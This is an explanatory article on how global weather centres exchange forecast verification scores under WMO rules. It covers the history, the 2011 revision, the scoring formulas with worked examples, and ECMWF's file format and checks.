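# The international exchange of weather forecast verification scores, and what AI model evaluation can learn from it

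## What weather centres exchange and how the practice began

More than a dozen weather centres run computer forecasts for the whole globe. Each centre scores how well its past forecasts matched what happened, which meteorologists call verification. The centres follow scoring rules that they have agreed in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water. In a monthly score exchange, they send their results to a lead centre, which checks, archives and publishes them. The lead centre for ordinary single forecasts is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Reading, England. ECMWF also submits scores of its own.

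Weather centres need common rules to compare their scores. Suppose centre A announces that its five-day forecasts have an average error of 45 metres, and centre B announces 50 metres. The metres refer to the height at which pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up, which forecasters often use to describe the large-scale pressure pattern. Nobody can tell from these two numbers which centre forecasts better. A may have scored only the tropics, where that height varies little from day to day and errors stay small whatever the quality of the model. A may have compared its forecasts on a coarse grid, which smooths away small features that add to the error on B's finer grid. A may have used its own estimate of the atmosphere as the reference, while B used balloon measurements. The two may also have averaged differently. If A's error was 30 metres in one month and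 60 in the next, the plain average is 45, but squaring the monthly errors, averaging the squares and taking the root gives about 47.

The number of forecasts in an average also matters. ECMWF (2013) warned in slides on verification that pooling results over a long period or a large area masks differences in performance, and that a pooled score is weighted towards the most common weather, days with nothing severe. So A and B can compare their claims only after they agree on the same region, grid, reference and averaging rule. Richardson and Mittermaier (2011), in *The importance of standardised verification procedures for inter-comparison of global NWP model forecasts*, gave this as the reason for having WMO procedures.

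### Forecasts, analyses and scores

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) uses a computer model to forecast the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. The model uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature, moisture and pressure will change over a short interval, then repeats the calculation from the result until it reaches day five or day ten. A model with finer grid spacing can represent smaller weather systems but needs much more computing power. In November 2000, for example, ECMWF cut the spacing of its main ten-day forecast from 60 to 40 kilometres (Lalaurette and Ferranti, 2001, *Verification statistics and evaluations of ECMWF forecasts in 2000-2001*).

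A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call the analysis. No network of instruments measures the atmosphere everywhere, so a centre takes a short forecast from its previous run as a first guess and corrects it with the observations that have come in. The result is a complete gridded estimate for a given hour. The centre uses it to start the next forecast and to check older ones. For example, it compares a five-day forecast made on Monday with the analysis for Saturday. The weakness of this method is that each centre makes its own analysis, with its own model and choice of data, so centres that score themselves this way use slightly different references.

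Radiosondes, balloon-borne instruments that measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise, offer a more independent check. But the balloons go up from fixed stations, most of them on land in the northern hemisphere, and the small number of southern stations makes the scores there noisier, according to WMO's *Expert Team to Evaluate the Impact of Changes of the GOS on GDPS* (2000), the report of a meeting on how changes in the observing network affect forecasts. The exchange therefore uses both radiosondes and analyses, which often agree. Lalaurette and Ferranti found that radiosondes confirmed most of their conclusions from analyses, although ECMWF's low-level tropical forecasts did better relative to other centres' when scored against radiosondes.

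A forecast can be partly right without skill, since anyone can predict that Europe will be colder in January than in July. Verifiers therefore use climatology, the long-term average for a place and date, as a baseline, and look at the anomaly, the difference between a value and that average. The two best-known scores for single forecasts are the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the error, and the anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the pattern of forecast anomalies over an area matches the pattern in the analysis. A perfect match gives a correlation of 1. The Spanish edition of the WMO bulletin, Boletín OMM, gives 0.6 as the generally accepted minimum for a useful forecast of pressure-surface height and traces this convention to work from 1980. ECMWF has long used the number of days ahead that its forecasts stay above 0.6 as a headline figure.

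All this applies to single, or "deterministic", forecasts, in which one run of the model gives one future state of the atmosphere. Centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states or models, and estimate probabilities from the spread of their members. In the winter of 2000–2001, a fault in ECMWF's 51-member ensemble made its spread about 30 per cent too small by day six, and on many days forecasters found no clear alternative to the main forecast among the members. Scores for single forecasts do not measure spread, so ensembles have their own scores and their own lead centre, at the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA).

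A verification score is a number that summarises many pairs of forecast and outcome under stated rules. *Forecast verification*, a guide from JWGFVR, the working group on verification research that advises WMO's rule-makers, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches the observed conditions, from its value, which is how much it helps somebody make a better decision. The exchanged scores measure quality, and for most of the exchange's history they covered only broad features of the free atmosphere: heights, winds and temperatures well above the ground. A centre's standing in the exchange is therefore a poor guide to how well it forecasts a thunderstorm over one town.

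### From occasional comparisons to a standing exchange

The centres shared observations for decades before they shared scores. Rasmussen recounts that the Fourth World Meteorological Congress approved the World Weather Watch in April 1963. Under this programme, countries observe the atmosphere together and share the data. Comparisons of forecasts came later, first as separate projects. *Results of the WMO/CAS NWP data study and intercomparison project* (Bengtsson and Lange, 1981) reported on one such project, sponsored by WMO's research commission, the Commission for Atmospheric Sciences (CAS). It covered northern-hemisphere forecasts from 1979 and 1980. Lange and Hellsten (1983) reported on forecasts for 1983 under the same project. Each report covered a set period, so they look like forerunners of the exchange rather than its first rounds.

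The best-supported reading is that centres compared forecasts in separate projects in the early 1980s and began sending one another scores under common rules in 1992. The 1992 date comes from a passing remark by Lalaurette and Ferranti, who wrote that ECMWF's lead over other models at day six was the widest since the exchange of scores "was set up in 1992". They were writing nine years later at a centre that took part, so the date is credible, though they were not writing a history. WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2012) gives no year and describes the standard procedures only as dating from "many years ago". Centres may also have exchanged some scores regularly during the 1980s.

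The Commission for Basic Systems (CBS), WMO's commission for operational matters, was responsible for those rules and kept them in the manual for the Global Data-Processing System, the network of centres that turn observations into forecasts. By the late 1990s the exchange was routine enough for WMO to study its results. In November 1997 a working group set up a sub-group, which first asked how much scores depend on the choice of climatology. In 2000 its successor had tables of monthly scores from seven centres to work from. In 2001 Lalaurette and Ferranti called the exchange "the basic common ground" for comparing ECMWF with other centres.

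The Working Group on Numerical Experimentation (WGNE) dealt with many of the same models from the research side. It reported jointly to CAS and to the scientific committee of the World Climate Research Programme, and at its 1999 session it described its basic task as fostering the development of atmospheric models for both weather and climate. It worked closely with the operational centres and reviewed their progress at each session, including their verification of forecasts of rain and tropical cyclone tracks. By its 2002 session, WGNE was also sponsoring a project in which about 25 modelling groups had run the same standard experiment, a simulation of the atmosphere from 1979 almost to the present, and sent the output to an American laboratory for diagnosis. A centre can learn from the exchanged monthly scores that its errors are larger than a rival's, but it needs experiments like this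 one to learn why.

A survey of verification methods for WGNE in the same period reported a general consensus that comparing the scores of different models can be useful, but only with great care. WGNE's work sometimes overlapped with that of the CBS experts. In 2012, for example, the CBS experts agreed to propose two new regions, poleward of 60 degrees north and south, after WGNE and a WMO panel on polar research asked for scores for the Arctic and Antarctic.

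### The revision of 2011 and the rules for surface weather

By 2008 the CBS procedures were becoming outdated. At a meeting in Toulouse that year, the chair of the CBS team for forecasting systems proposed a small coordination group to update them. CBS endorsed the idea at its fourteenth session, held in Dubrovnik from 25 March to 2 April 2009 according to WMO's *Commission for Basic Systems Fourteenth session* (2009). WMO's *CBS Implementation Coordination Team* (2010) records that the session also raised the possibility of lead centres for the verification of single forecasts. David Richardson of ECMWF chaired the new group, and its handful of members came from the forecasting centres that would have to score themselves by its rules.

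The group rewrote the procedures for the upper air within a year, and CBS approved them in November 2010 along with ECMWF's offer to act as lead centre. The exchange was still informal at that point. WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2011), on a meeting in Montreal that January, describes centres e-mailing one another monthly averages in a fixed text format. The group planned to have them deposit daily scores on a common server instead.

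In May 2011 the sixteenth World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of WMO's member states, approved the changes and named ECMWF as lead centre. ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)* cites this decision as its mandate. According to Richardson and Mittermaier, the new rules reduced the spacing of the grid on which centres compare forecast and analysis from 2.5 degrees to 1.5, and prescribed a method for moving a forecast from the model's own grid to that common one. They also required every centre to use the same climatology, supplied by ECMWF, and added scores for forecast activity, meaning how much a forecast field varies compared with the real atmosphere. The group had found that centres did not all follow the old rules in the same way, and that some had made plain errors.

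After the vote in Congress, the centres still had to change their software. A year later the group drew up a table of fourteen centres and their progress. ECMWF had been computing scores the new way since 2010, and the British and Russian centres had had most or part of the work running since January 2012. The Canadian centre had done part of the work, and most of the others gave dates later in 2012. Four, including the German and Chinese centres, gave no date. The revision took about four years from the proposal in Toulouse to the expected start of production in the new format, even though it covered variables on which the experts largely agreed.

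Surface weather took longer to join the exchange, which still contained no surface variables in 2012. The large centres did verify their forecasts of rain, two-metre temperature and ten-metre wind, but mostly over their own countries and by their own methods. The coordination group saw that a common rule would be hard to write. Hills and coastlines make wind and temperature very local, so a score depends heavily on how a centre derives a forecast for a weather station from the model's grid points. Lists of stations change over time, and each centre uses its own tests to reject suspect readings. The group also had yet to choose the scores, the baseline, the averaging rules and the method for confidence intervals. As a stopgap, ECMWF collected rain forecasts from the Japanese, American and British centres and scored them itself.

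Two years later, at a meeting in Geneva on 22–24 October 2014, a CBS expert team agreed on draft rules for standard surface verification, according to ECMWF. ECMWF undertook to collect and archive the surface scores as well.

Since then WMO has renamed nearly everything involved. The Global Data-Processing System of the 2000 report had become the Global Data-processing and Forecasting System (GDPFS) by 2009, and it is now the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS). Responsibility has passed from CBS to the Commission for Observation, Infrastructure and Information Systems (INFCOM). Both new names appear in the June 2024 amendments to the governing manual, WMO (2023), which has kept the number WMO-No. 485 throughout. ECMWF's lead-centre pages and most of the literature still use the older names.

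### Why rival centres take part

The centres had reasons to keep their forecast errors private. From the 1980s, several governments pressed their weather services to earn money. According to WMO, services that had cooperated then began to compete, some started charging for data they had once given away, and the 1995 Congress faced the prospect of a complete breakdown of international data exchange. If the date of 1992 is right, the centres set up the score exchange during this dispute. One likely reason it could go ahead is that a table of monthly errors contains no observations or forecasts that another service could sell.

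The centres also depend on one another's observations, and the scores help them see the effect of losing some of them. On 26 February 1999 the sounding instrument on the American satellite NOAA-11 failed, which halved the coverage of the satellite soundings that the United States sent to other centres. The WMO expert team of 2000 looked for the effect of this loss in the exchanged scores. In three-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere, where satellite soundings matter most, errors rose significantly between February and April at five of the seven centres. They fell at the British Met Office and rose only slightly at the American centre, the only two of the seven that had begun to use data from a newer satellite, NOAA-15, by April. In the northern hemisphere, where earlier experiments had led the team to expect much less effect, errors changed in roughly the same way at all seven centres.

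The team called this evidence only indicative. The loss was unusually large, and the centres were changing their own systems in the same weeks. ECMWF, for example, went from 31 to 50 model levels on 9 March. NOAA-15 also carried a better instrument, so the contrast mixes the harm from lost data with the gain from new data. Still, the case shows that other centres' figures can help a centre tell a lost instrument from a spell of difficult weather, which would have been hard from its own curve alone.

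ECMWF used the same idea daily. Forecast errors fall in a quiet winter even if the model has not improved, so Lalaurette and Ferranti compared ECMWF's error each day with the average error of the American, German, British and Canadian models. They assumed that unpredictable weather increases every model's errors equally, which is only roughly true because one model may do worse than the rest with a particular kind of flow. The comparison still showed that ECMWF did poorly over Europe in August 1999, and that gains at day five built up steeply from about September 2000, when the centre introduced a new way of handling observations. They made the same argument for the northern hemisphere using the exchanged monthly scores. ECMWF's errors there dropped in the winter of 2000–2001 while those of some other models did not, so Lalaurette and Ferranti credited the forecasting system rather than a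 mild season. In summer they found little difference between ECMWF and the rest.

WMO's official reasons are close to these. At the Montreal meeting in 2011, the Canadian host, André Méthot, said that centres needed common standards to compare themselves and improve their systems. A WMO official added that running forecasts without verifying them was inconsistent with the principles of quality management. Such statements are expected at the opening of a meeting, and they carry less weight than the use ECMWF made of its competitors' errors. The official reasons also include the interests of forecasters in national weather services, many of which run no global model and work from the products of several large centres. WMO's *Forecast Verifications* lists two goals for the arrangement, which are to show the centres where they can improve and to help such users make the best use of the centres'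 products.

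## How a centre computes the standard scores

Suppose a weather centre starts a ten-day global forecast from its analysis for midnight UTC on a Monday. The forecast includes the 500 hPa height over the whole globe for Saturday, five days ahead. On Saturday, the centre can calculate the forecast's error by comparing it with a new analysis and new balloon measurements. Appendix 2.2.33 of the WMO manual contains the procedure for single forecasts of the upper air. Surface weather, ensembles, ocean waves and tropical cyclones have separate procedures.

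WMO wants the scores to be comparable in a scientifically valid way, but also as simple and easy to implement as possible. It gives reasons for some of its rules, such as the choice of grid. For the others, readers have to infer the likely reason from how the scores behave. The rules may change soon, as delegates will consider further amendments to the manual in Geneva on 23–27 November 2026, according to WMO's *Notification of the fourth session* (2026).

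### Fields, times and areas

Outside the tropics, every centre must score twelve fields: sea-level pressure, height and temperature at three pressure levels (850, 500 and 250 hPa), and wind at five (925, 850, 700, 500 and 250 hPa). The 850 hPa level is about 1.5 km up and the 250 hPa level about 10 km, near the jet streams, so the list covers most of the depth in which weather systems develop. In the tropics, WMO requires only height, temperature and wind at 850 and 250 hPa, so centres don't have to score 500 hPa height there. The small day-to-day variation of tropical heights can be at most part of the reason, because WMO still requires heights at 850 and 250 hPa, which also vary little.

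Centres compute separate scores for forecasts that start at 0000 UTC and at 1200 UTC. Most radiosondes go up at about these hours, and WMO's common climatology covers both. Separate scores let a reader compare a centre that runs a long forecast only once a day with other centres' forecasts from the same hour. A centre that starts its forecasts at other hours must score those forecasts and label them.

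For each start time, the centre computes scores at 24-hour steps from 24 to 240 hours, or to the end of the forecast if that comes sooner. Every step is a whole number of days, so a forecast that starts at midnight is always compared with a midnight analysis. For example, Monday's midnight forecast is compared with Saturday's midnight analysis at the 120-hour step.

The centre then repeats the calculation for nine areas. Three are belts that together cover the globe: the northern extratropics from 20°N to the pole, the southern extratropics from 20°S to the pole, and the tropics in between. Four are boxes over North America, Europe with North Africa, Asia, and Australia with New Zealand. The other two are the polar regions beyond 60 degrees. The areas overlap, so a bad forecast over Oslo raises the error for Europe and, by a smaller amount, for the northern extratropics. A forecaster in Tokyo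 can use the figure for Asia instead of guessing from a hemispheric average.

A centre that runs ten-day forecasts from both start times produces 800 scores a day for the 500 hPa height alone. Eight areas, ten steps and two start times make 160 comparisons with analyses each day, and each comparison yields three required scores. Another 160 comparisons with radiosondes yield two scores each.

### From the model's grid to the common grid

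To score the forecast against an analysis, the centre first puts both on a grid with a point every 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude. With rows at the equator and the poles, this grid has 121 rows of 240 points, or 29,040 points. Neighbouring points are about 167 kilometres apart from north to south. The grid is far coarser than the models, and WMO says the choice takes into account the range of resolutions among current models, the size of the features they can represent, the resolution of the available climatologies, the amount of computing needed, and the wish to follow trends back to older forecasts.

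A 1.5-degree grid allows fair comparisons between old forecasts and modern ones because it keeps most of what the older models could forecast. A model can represent a weather system properly only if the system spans several of its grid lengths. ECMWF's main model had a spacing of 60 kilometres until November 2000, so it could handle features a few hundred kilometres across and not much smaller. On a grid with points every ten kilometres, its forecasts would have had no real detail to score at the smallest scales. However, because the 1.5-degree grid is so coarse, the scores against analyses do not measure whether a modern model puts a feature 50 kilometres wide in the right place.

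Centres can move a field to a coarser grid in several ways, and the choice affects the score. WMO's principle is that the result should keep features as small as the new grid can hold, with no extra smoothing. The method depends on how the model stores its fields:

- Some models store a field as a sum of waves around the globe, which meteorologists call a spectral representation. The centre drops the shortest waves and keeps those with up to 120 cycles around the globe, a cut-off known as T120. The shortest wave that remains is 3 degrees long at the equator. This is twice the grid spacing, and a grid cannot represent anything shorter.
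- Other models store a value for each grid cell. The centre then averages the cells that fall within each cell of the common grid, in proportion to the area they cover.

As an example of the second method, suppose a model has a point every 0.25 degrees, so that one cell of the common grid covers 36 model cells. If the forecast height is 5,500 metres in 27 of them and 5,540 in the other nine, the common grid gets the average, 5,510 metres, ignoring slight differences in cell area. A centre that copied the value from the middle cell would get 5,500 or 5,540, depending on where a small feature lay. A centre that averaged over a much wider area would blur the misplaced highs and lows in its forecast, and could reduce its error without changing the model.

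The centre compares the forecast with its own analysis for Saturday. WMO does not explain this choice, but it is practical because the centre already holds that analysis, on the same grid and in the same format as the forecast. Using one centre's analysis for everybody could also favour that centre, because any analysis shares some of the errors of the model used to produce it. The experts who revised the rules knew that the centres' references would still differ, and WMO records that they recommended a study of the differences at their Montreal meeting in 2011.

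### From the model's grid to the balloons

The centre also compares the forecast with radiosonde measurements, for every required field except sea-level pressure. For this comparison, all centres use a common list of stations instead of the common grid. A lead centre for radiosonde monitoring updates the list once a year, preferably after consulting all the forecasting centres, usually by email. WMO requires that data from the chosen stations reach every centre regularly and be of sufficient quality. ECMWF tells the centres when a new list is ready and on what date to switch to it, so that they all score their forecasts against the same stations.

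Centres must also screen out readings with large errors, because a single bad reading can sharply raise a score that squares the errors. If a forecast is 25 metres out at each of 100 stations, its RMSE is 25 metres. If a transmission fault makes one station report a height that differs from the forecast by 500 metres, the RMSE rises to 56 metres. WMO recommends that each centre leave out the readings that its own analysis system rejected. Some centres also correct the readings for known biases, such as the effect of sunlight on the instrument, and they should use the corrected values for scoring.

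As a result, the centres use the same list of stations but not exactly the same readings. Participants at the Montreal meeting found no simple way to exclude poor data and still give every centre identical observations.

For each balloon, the centre takes the forecast value at the nearest point of the model's native grid, the one on which the model runs. WMO gives no reason for this rule either. The 1.5-degree grid would be too coarse, since near the equator a station can lie almost 120 kilometres from the closest point, compared with at most about 20 kilometres on a 0.25-degree grid. Interpolating between the surrounding points would smooth the forecast slightly, and centres could do it in different ways, whereas taking the nearest point leaves no choice of method. In 2011 the Montreal meeting noted that some centres might not yet be following the rule. According to WMO, by May 2012 the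 Canadian centre had compared scores from several interpolation methods and assessed the effect of using the nearest point.

### The formulas

WMO leaves the formulas to the lead centre, which publishes them in ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements*. Below, $f_i$ is the forecast value at point $i$, $v_i$ is the verifying value from the analysis or the radiosonde, $c_i$ is the climatological value, $w_i$ is the weight of the point, and $W$ is the sum of the weights over all $n$ points in the area.

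The mean error is the weighted average of the differences:

$$ME = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(f_i - v_i)$$

A positive value means that the forecast was too high on average. Errors of opposite sign cancel, so a forecast can have a mean error of zero and still be badly wrong everywhere. The RMSE avoids this by squaring each difference first:

$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(f_i - v_i)^2}$$

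Wind has a direction as well as a speed, so centres use a version of the RMSE in which the difference is between two arrows. If $\vec{V}_{f}$ and $\vec{V}_{v}$ are the forecast and verifying winds, the root mean square vector wind error is

$$RMSE_{wind} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\left|\vec{V}_{f} - \vec{V}_{v}\right|_i^2}$$

Suppose a model forecasts a west wind of 10 metres per second and the actual wind blows from the south at the same speed. The speed error is zero, but the vector error is 14.1 metres per second, the square root of 10² + 10². WMO requires both the vector error and the mean error of wind speed. The mean speed error shows whether a model's winds are systematically too strong or too weak, which the vector error alone cannot show.

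The weights depend on the reference. When the reference is an analysis, the centre weights each grid point by the cosine of its latitude. JMA (2023) notes that averages over a large region need weights that allow for the differences in area between latitudes. Every row of the common grid has 240 points, but the rows get shorter towards the poles, so the points are closer together. At 60°N, where the cosine is 0.5, neighbouring points in a row are half as far apart as at the equator. The region north of 60°N holds about 45 per cent of the grid points in the northern extratropics but only about 20 per cent of the area. With equal weights, this region would count for more than twice its share.

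When a centre verifies forecasts against radiosondes, it gives every observation equal weight. The hemispheric score therefore depends mostly on regions with many stations, and an ocean without radiosondes does not affect it.

The anomaly correlation needs one more ingredient, the climatology. Let $f'_i = f_i - c_i$ be the forecast anomaly and $v'_i = v_i - c_i$ the analysed anomaly, and let $\bar{f'}$ and $\bar{v'}$ be their weighted means over the area. Then

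$$r = \frac{\sum w_i\,(f'_i - \bar{f'})(v'_i - \bar{v'})}{\sqrt{\sum w_i\,(f'_i - \bar{f'})^2\;\sum w_i\,(v'_i - \bar{v'})^2}}$$

Some textbooks leave out the two means. ECMWF includes them, so being too high by the same amount everywhere does not lower a forecast's correlation. That bias appears in the mean error instead. The common climatology gives a value for each day of the year on the 1.5-degree grid, so it needs no interpolation. For the 2011 revision, ECMWF derived it from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis in which one fixed system reprocesses decades of past observations (ECMWF, 2011). WMO wants a common climatology for consistency, because the same forecast gets a different correlation with a different $c_i$.

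Sea-level pressure has an additional score called S1, which measures errors in the pressure gradient, the rate at which pressure changes with distance. Forecasters care about the gradient because it largely determines the wind. At each point, the centre takes the gradients from west to east and from south to north, approximated by differences between points on the common grid. It adds up the errors in the gradients and divides by the sum of the larger gradients, whether forecast or analysed:

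$$S1 = 100\;\frac{\sum w_i\left(\left|\frac{\partial (f-v)}{\partial x}\right| + \left|\frac{\partial (f-v)}{\partial y}\right|\right)_i}{\sum w_i\left(\max\left(\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,\left|\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right|\right) + \max\left(\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\right|,\left|\frac{\partial v}{\partial y}\right|\right)\right)_i}$$

Suppose that between neighbouring points the forecast pressure rises by 4 hPa towards the east and 2 hPa towards the north, while the analysed pressure rises by 5 hPa and 3 hPa. The errors in these gradients add up to 2 hPa. Taking the larger of the forecast and analysed gradient in each direction gives a total of 8 hPa, so S1 is 100 × 2/8 = 25. A perfect forecast scores 0, but so does one that is 10 hPa too high everywhere, because all its gradients are right. The worst score is 200, when every forecast gradient has the right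 size but the wrong sign. Centres compute S1 only against the analysis, where every point has neighbours at regular distances.

### RMSE and anomaly correlation on four points

Monday's forecast for Europe covers several hundred grid points, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The heights below are in metres and are invented. The first two points are at 30°N, where the cosine of the latitude is 0.866, and the other two are at 60°N, where it is 0.5.

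| Point | Weight | Climatology | Forecast | Analysis | Error | Forecast anomaly | Analysed anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30°N, 0°E) | 0.866 | 5,800 | 5,850 | 5,840 | +10 | +50 | +40 |
| B (30°N, 15°E) | 0.866 | 5,800 | 5,760 | 5,780 | −20 | −40 | −20 |
| C (60°N, 0°E) | 0.5 | 5,400 | 5,460 | 5,500 | −40 | +60 | +100 |
| D (60°N, 15°E) | 0.5 | 5,400 | 5,350 | 5,320 | +30 | −50 | −80 |

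The weights add up to 2.732. The squared errors are 100, 400, 1,600 and 900, and their weighted sum is 0.866 × 500 + 0.5 × 2,500 = 1,683. Dividing by 2.732 gives a mean squared error of 616, and the square root is an RMSE of 24.8 metres. With equal weights it would be 27.4 metres, because the large errors at 60°N would count in full. The weighted mean error is −5 metres, so on average the forecast was slightly too low.

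For the anomaly correlation, the centre first subtracts the weighted mean from each set of anomalies. The mean is +5 metres for the forecast and +10 for the analysis, which leaves +45, −45, +55 and −55 for the forecast, and +30, −30, +90 and −90 for the analysis. The weighted sum of the products is 7,288. The weighted sums of the squares are 6,532 for the forecast and 9,659 for the analysis, and the square root of their product is 7,943. The correlation is 7,288 divided by 7,943, or 0.92.

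The same four points show why centres subtract the climatology. If they correlated the heights themselves, this forecast would score 0.99, and one that just repeated the climatology would score 0.96, because the 500 hPa surface is normally higher at 30°N than at 60°N. ECMWF (2015) warns that the yearly cycle can also inflate such correlations.

The correlation and the RMSE also respond to different faults. If the forecast heights were 20 metres higher at all four points, the correlation would still be 0.92, but the mean error would be +15 metres and the RMSE would rise to 28.6 metres. If every forecast anomaly were half as large, the correlation would again be 0.92, but the RMSE would rise to 39 metres. A high correlation therefore means that the forecast put the highs and lows in roughly the right places, but readers need the other scores to tell whether their strength was right.

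### From daily scores to a monthly figure

The centre now has one RMSE and one correlation for one day. Comparing months or years requires averaging many of these daily scores. WMO lets centres take the ordinary mean of scores that are linear in the error, such as the mean error, but requires them to transform other scores before averaging.

To average the RMSE over several days, a centre averages the squares of the daily values and takes the square root of the result. If the RMSE is 20 metres on one day and 40 on the next, the mean squared errors are 400 and 1,600. Their average is 1,000, and its square root is 31.6 metres, whereas averaging the two RMSEs directly would give 30. Centres average the squares so that the result does not depend on how they split up the period. Pooling all the errors from both days into a single calculation would also give 31.6, provided that the centre used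 the same points on both days.

For correlations, WMO names a "Z-transform" without printing a formula. The usual meaning is the one introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The centre converts each correlation to $z$, averages the $z$ values and converts the result back. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 become 1.472 and 0.693. Their average is 1.083, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.79, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.75. Because correlations cannot exceed 1 and cluster as they approach it, the transformation stretches the scale near 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 increases $z$ by 0.36, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 increases it by only 0.08.

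Compared with an ordinary mean, these two rules give a single very bad day more weight in the monthly RMSE and less in the monthly correlation. Suppose a centre has an RMSE of 30 metres on 29 days of a month and 90 metres on the remaining day. The ordinary mean is 32 metres and the official average is 33.8. If its correlation is 0.9 on the 29 days and 0.3 on the bad one, the ordinary mean is 0.88 and the official average is 0.892. Anyone looking for occasional failures should therefore check the daily values, or at least the monthly RMSE alongside the correlation.

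A month's average covers the forecasts that verify in that month, whenever they started. The five-day forecasts for April are those started from 27 March to 25 April, and the ten-day forecasts are those started from 22 March to 20 April, so scores at every lead time cover the same thirty days of weather. If centres grouped forecasts by starting date, a storm on 5 May would affect the ten-day score for April but not the one-day score. Centres keep the averages for the 0000 and 1200 UTC forecasts separate here too.

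WMO limits annual averages to forecasts made one, three and five days ahead. The averages cover the vector wind error at 250 hPa in all areas and at 850 hPa in the tropics, and the RMSE of the 500 hPa height everywhere except the tropics. Monday's five-day forecast for Saturday therefore counts towards both the monthly and yearly figures.

According to WMO, the 2011 plan was for centres to send daily scores and for ECMWF to compute the monthly means. This would remove one opportunity for centres to apply the rules differently.

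### Required and recommended scores

Every participating centre must supply a mandatory set of scores and should supply a recommended set if it can. WMO divides the upper-air scores between the two sets as follows.

| | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Fields outside the tropics | Sea-level pressure; wind at five levels from 925 to 250 hPa; height and temperature at three levels from 850 to 250 hPa | Height, temperature and wind at 100 hPa; relative humidity at 850 and 700 hPa |
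| Fields in the tropics | Height, temperature and wind at 850 and 250 hPa | Relative humidity at 850 and 700 hPa |
| Forecast steps | Every 24 hours to 240 hours or the end of the forecast | Every 12 hours |
| Scores for wind | Vector wind error; mean error of wind speed | None |
| Scores for other fields | Mean error; RMSE; anomaly correlation (analysis only); S1 (sea-level pressure only) | Mean absolute error; size of forecast and analysed anomalies; standard deviation of forecast and analysed fields |

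The anomaly sizes and standard deviations in the last row measure forecast activity. In the four-point example, the root mean square anomaly is 49 metres for the forecast and 60 for the analysis, so the forecast highs and lows were too weak overall. The mandatory scores do not show this weakness directly, and centres do not have to report the activity measures.

In May 2012 the coordination group discussed a draft of a new manual that made relative humidity mandatory at 850 and 700 hPa and required scores every 12 hours. Both are only recommended in the current text. WMO records that the group agreed in principle that centres should verify the variables they make available to others, but that it also discussed whether this was scientifically feasible for all of them and which should be mandatory.

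The manual in force in 2012 recommended, but did not require, 12-hourly steps and humidity (at 700 hPa only), so the draft was stricter than both the earlier rules and today's. WMO gives no reason for relaxing it. One plausible explanation is that a shorter mandatory list is easier for every centre to complete, which fits the stated aim of keeping the procedure simple.

WMO kept other parts of the draft. The 2012 manual required wind scores at three levels outside the tropics. The draft added 925 and 700 hPa, and both are still mandatory. The formulas, printed in full in the draft, are now on the lead centre's website in the same form. Centres that start their forecasts at unusual hours must now send scores for them, which was optional in 2012.

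The largest change still under way concerns the radiosonde scores. WMO now recommends that centres compute scores for each station as well as for the nine areas, and it plans to phase out the exchange of area scores against observations. With scores for individual stations, a user could leave out any station that one of the centres did not use and compare the centres on the rest.

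## What the lead centres collect, check and publish

At the end of each month, each centre must send in the scores of every forecast that verified that month. WMO sets no fixed date but asks for the scores as soon as possible. The surface exchange is the easiest to follow because ECMWF has published the layout of the surface file, including the order of the numbers. ECMWF describes this layout as similar to the one for upper-air scores.

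### A month of results in one file

Each surface file contains one centre's results for one variable and one month. The file 201602_ecmf_rh2m.svs.gz, for example, holds ECMWF's scores for relative humidity at two metres in February 2016. The four letters after the date are the centre's WMO code. ECMWF's list of codes also includes egrr for Exeter and rjtd for Tokyo.

The file is plain text with one result per record. Labels in front of each result give the centre, model, month, start time, forecast length, station, variable, score and number of observations. If a record lacks a label, the value from the previous record applies, so a centre can save a lot of space by not repeating a station's number and position each time. For two-metre temperature, WMO requires three error scores at 26 forecast steps and two start times, or 156 results per station each month. A centre that scored 5,000 stations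 would send 780,000 results a month for temperature alone.

ECMWF gives an example from its forecasts for February 2016, using a station 50 metres above sea level on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. The model's nearest grid point is about 8 kilometres away, and its ground height there is 163 metres. A reader needs both heights to interpret a temperature score, because air usually gets colder with height. WMO therefore has centres correct the forecast by 0.0065 degrees per metre of height difference, which comes to 0.7 degrees here. Without the correction, the forecast would look too cold just because the model's ground is too high.

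The results in the example are for cloud cover, and the counts add up to 28 days. Each day, the model had less than two eighths of the sky covered at the start of the forecast, while the station reported at least two eighths, and six or more on 21 of the days. The mean error is −60.92. ECMWF gives the unit of cloud cover as eighths of the sky, but an error of 61 eighths is impossible, so the number must be a percentage. WMO's manual prescribes a third unit, a fraction between 0 and 1.

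The time label is ambiguous too, because ECMWF defines it once as the hour when the forecasts are valid and once as the hour when they start. WMO wants separate scores for each start time, so the second definition is presumably right. If a centre changes its model during the month, the labels for grid position and ground height should describe the latest version. A centre that refined its grid on 20 February would therefore send averages mostly of the old version's forecasts, labelled with the new version's coordinates.

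### Deposit, checks and queries

The centre uploads the file to a directory on ECMWF's server. ECMWF scans the directory periodically and checks the syntax of each new file. If the file passes, ECMWF moves it to the centre's archive folder and imports the contents into the score database. A routine submission needs no e-mail and probably no human attention.

A syntax check can find a garbled line, but not a wrong number in the right format. In the Sulawesi example, the model may have been badly wrong about the clouds or the calculation may have gone wrong, and the record would pass either way. Gaps are also easy to miss, because ECMWF tells centres to leave out any record whose value they don't know. A file that lacks 200 stations can still pass the syntax check, so somebody has to compare it with the previous month's file to notice.

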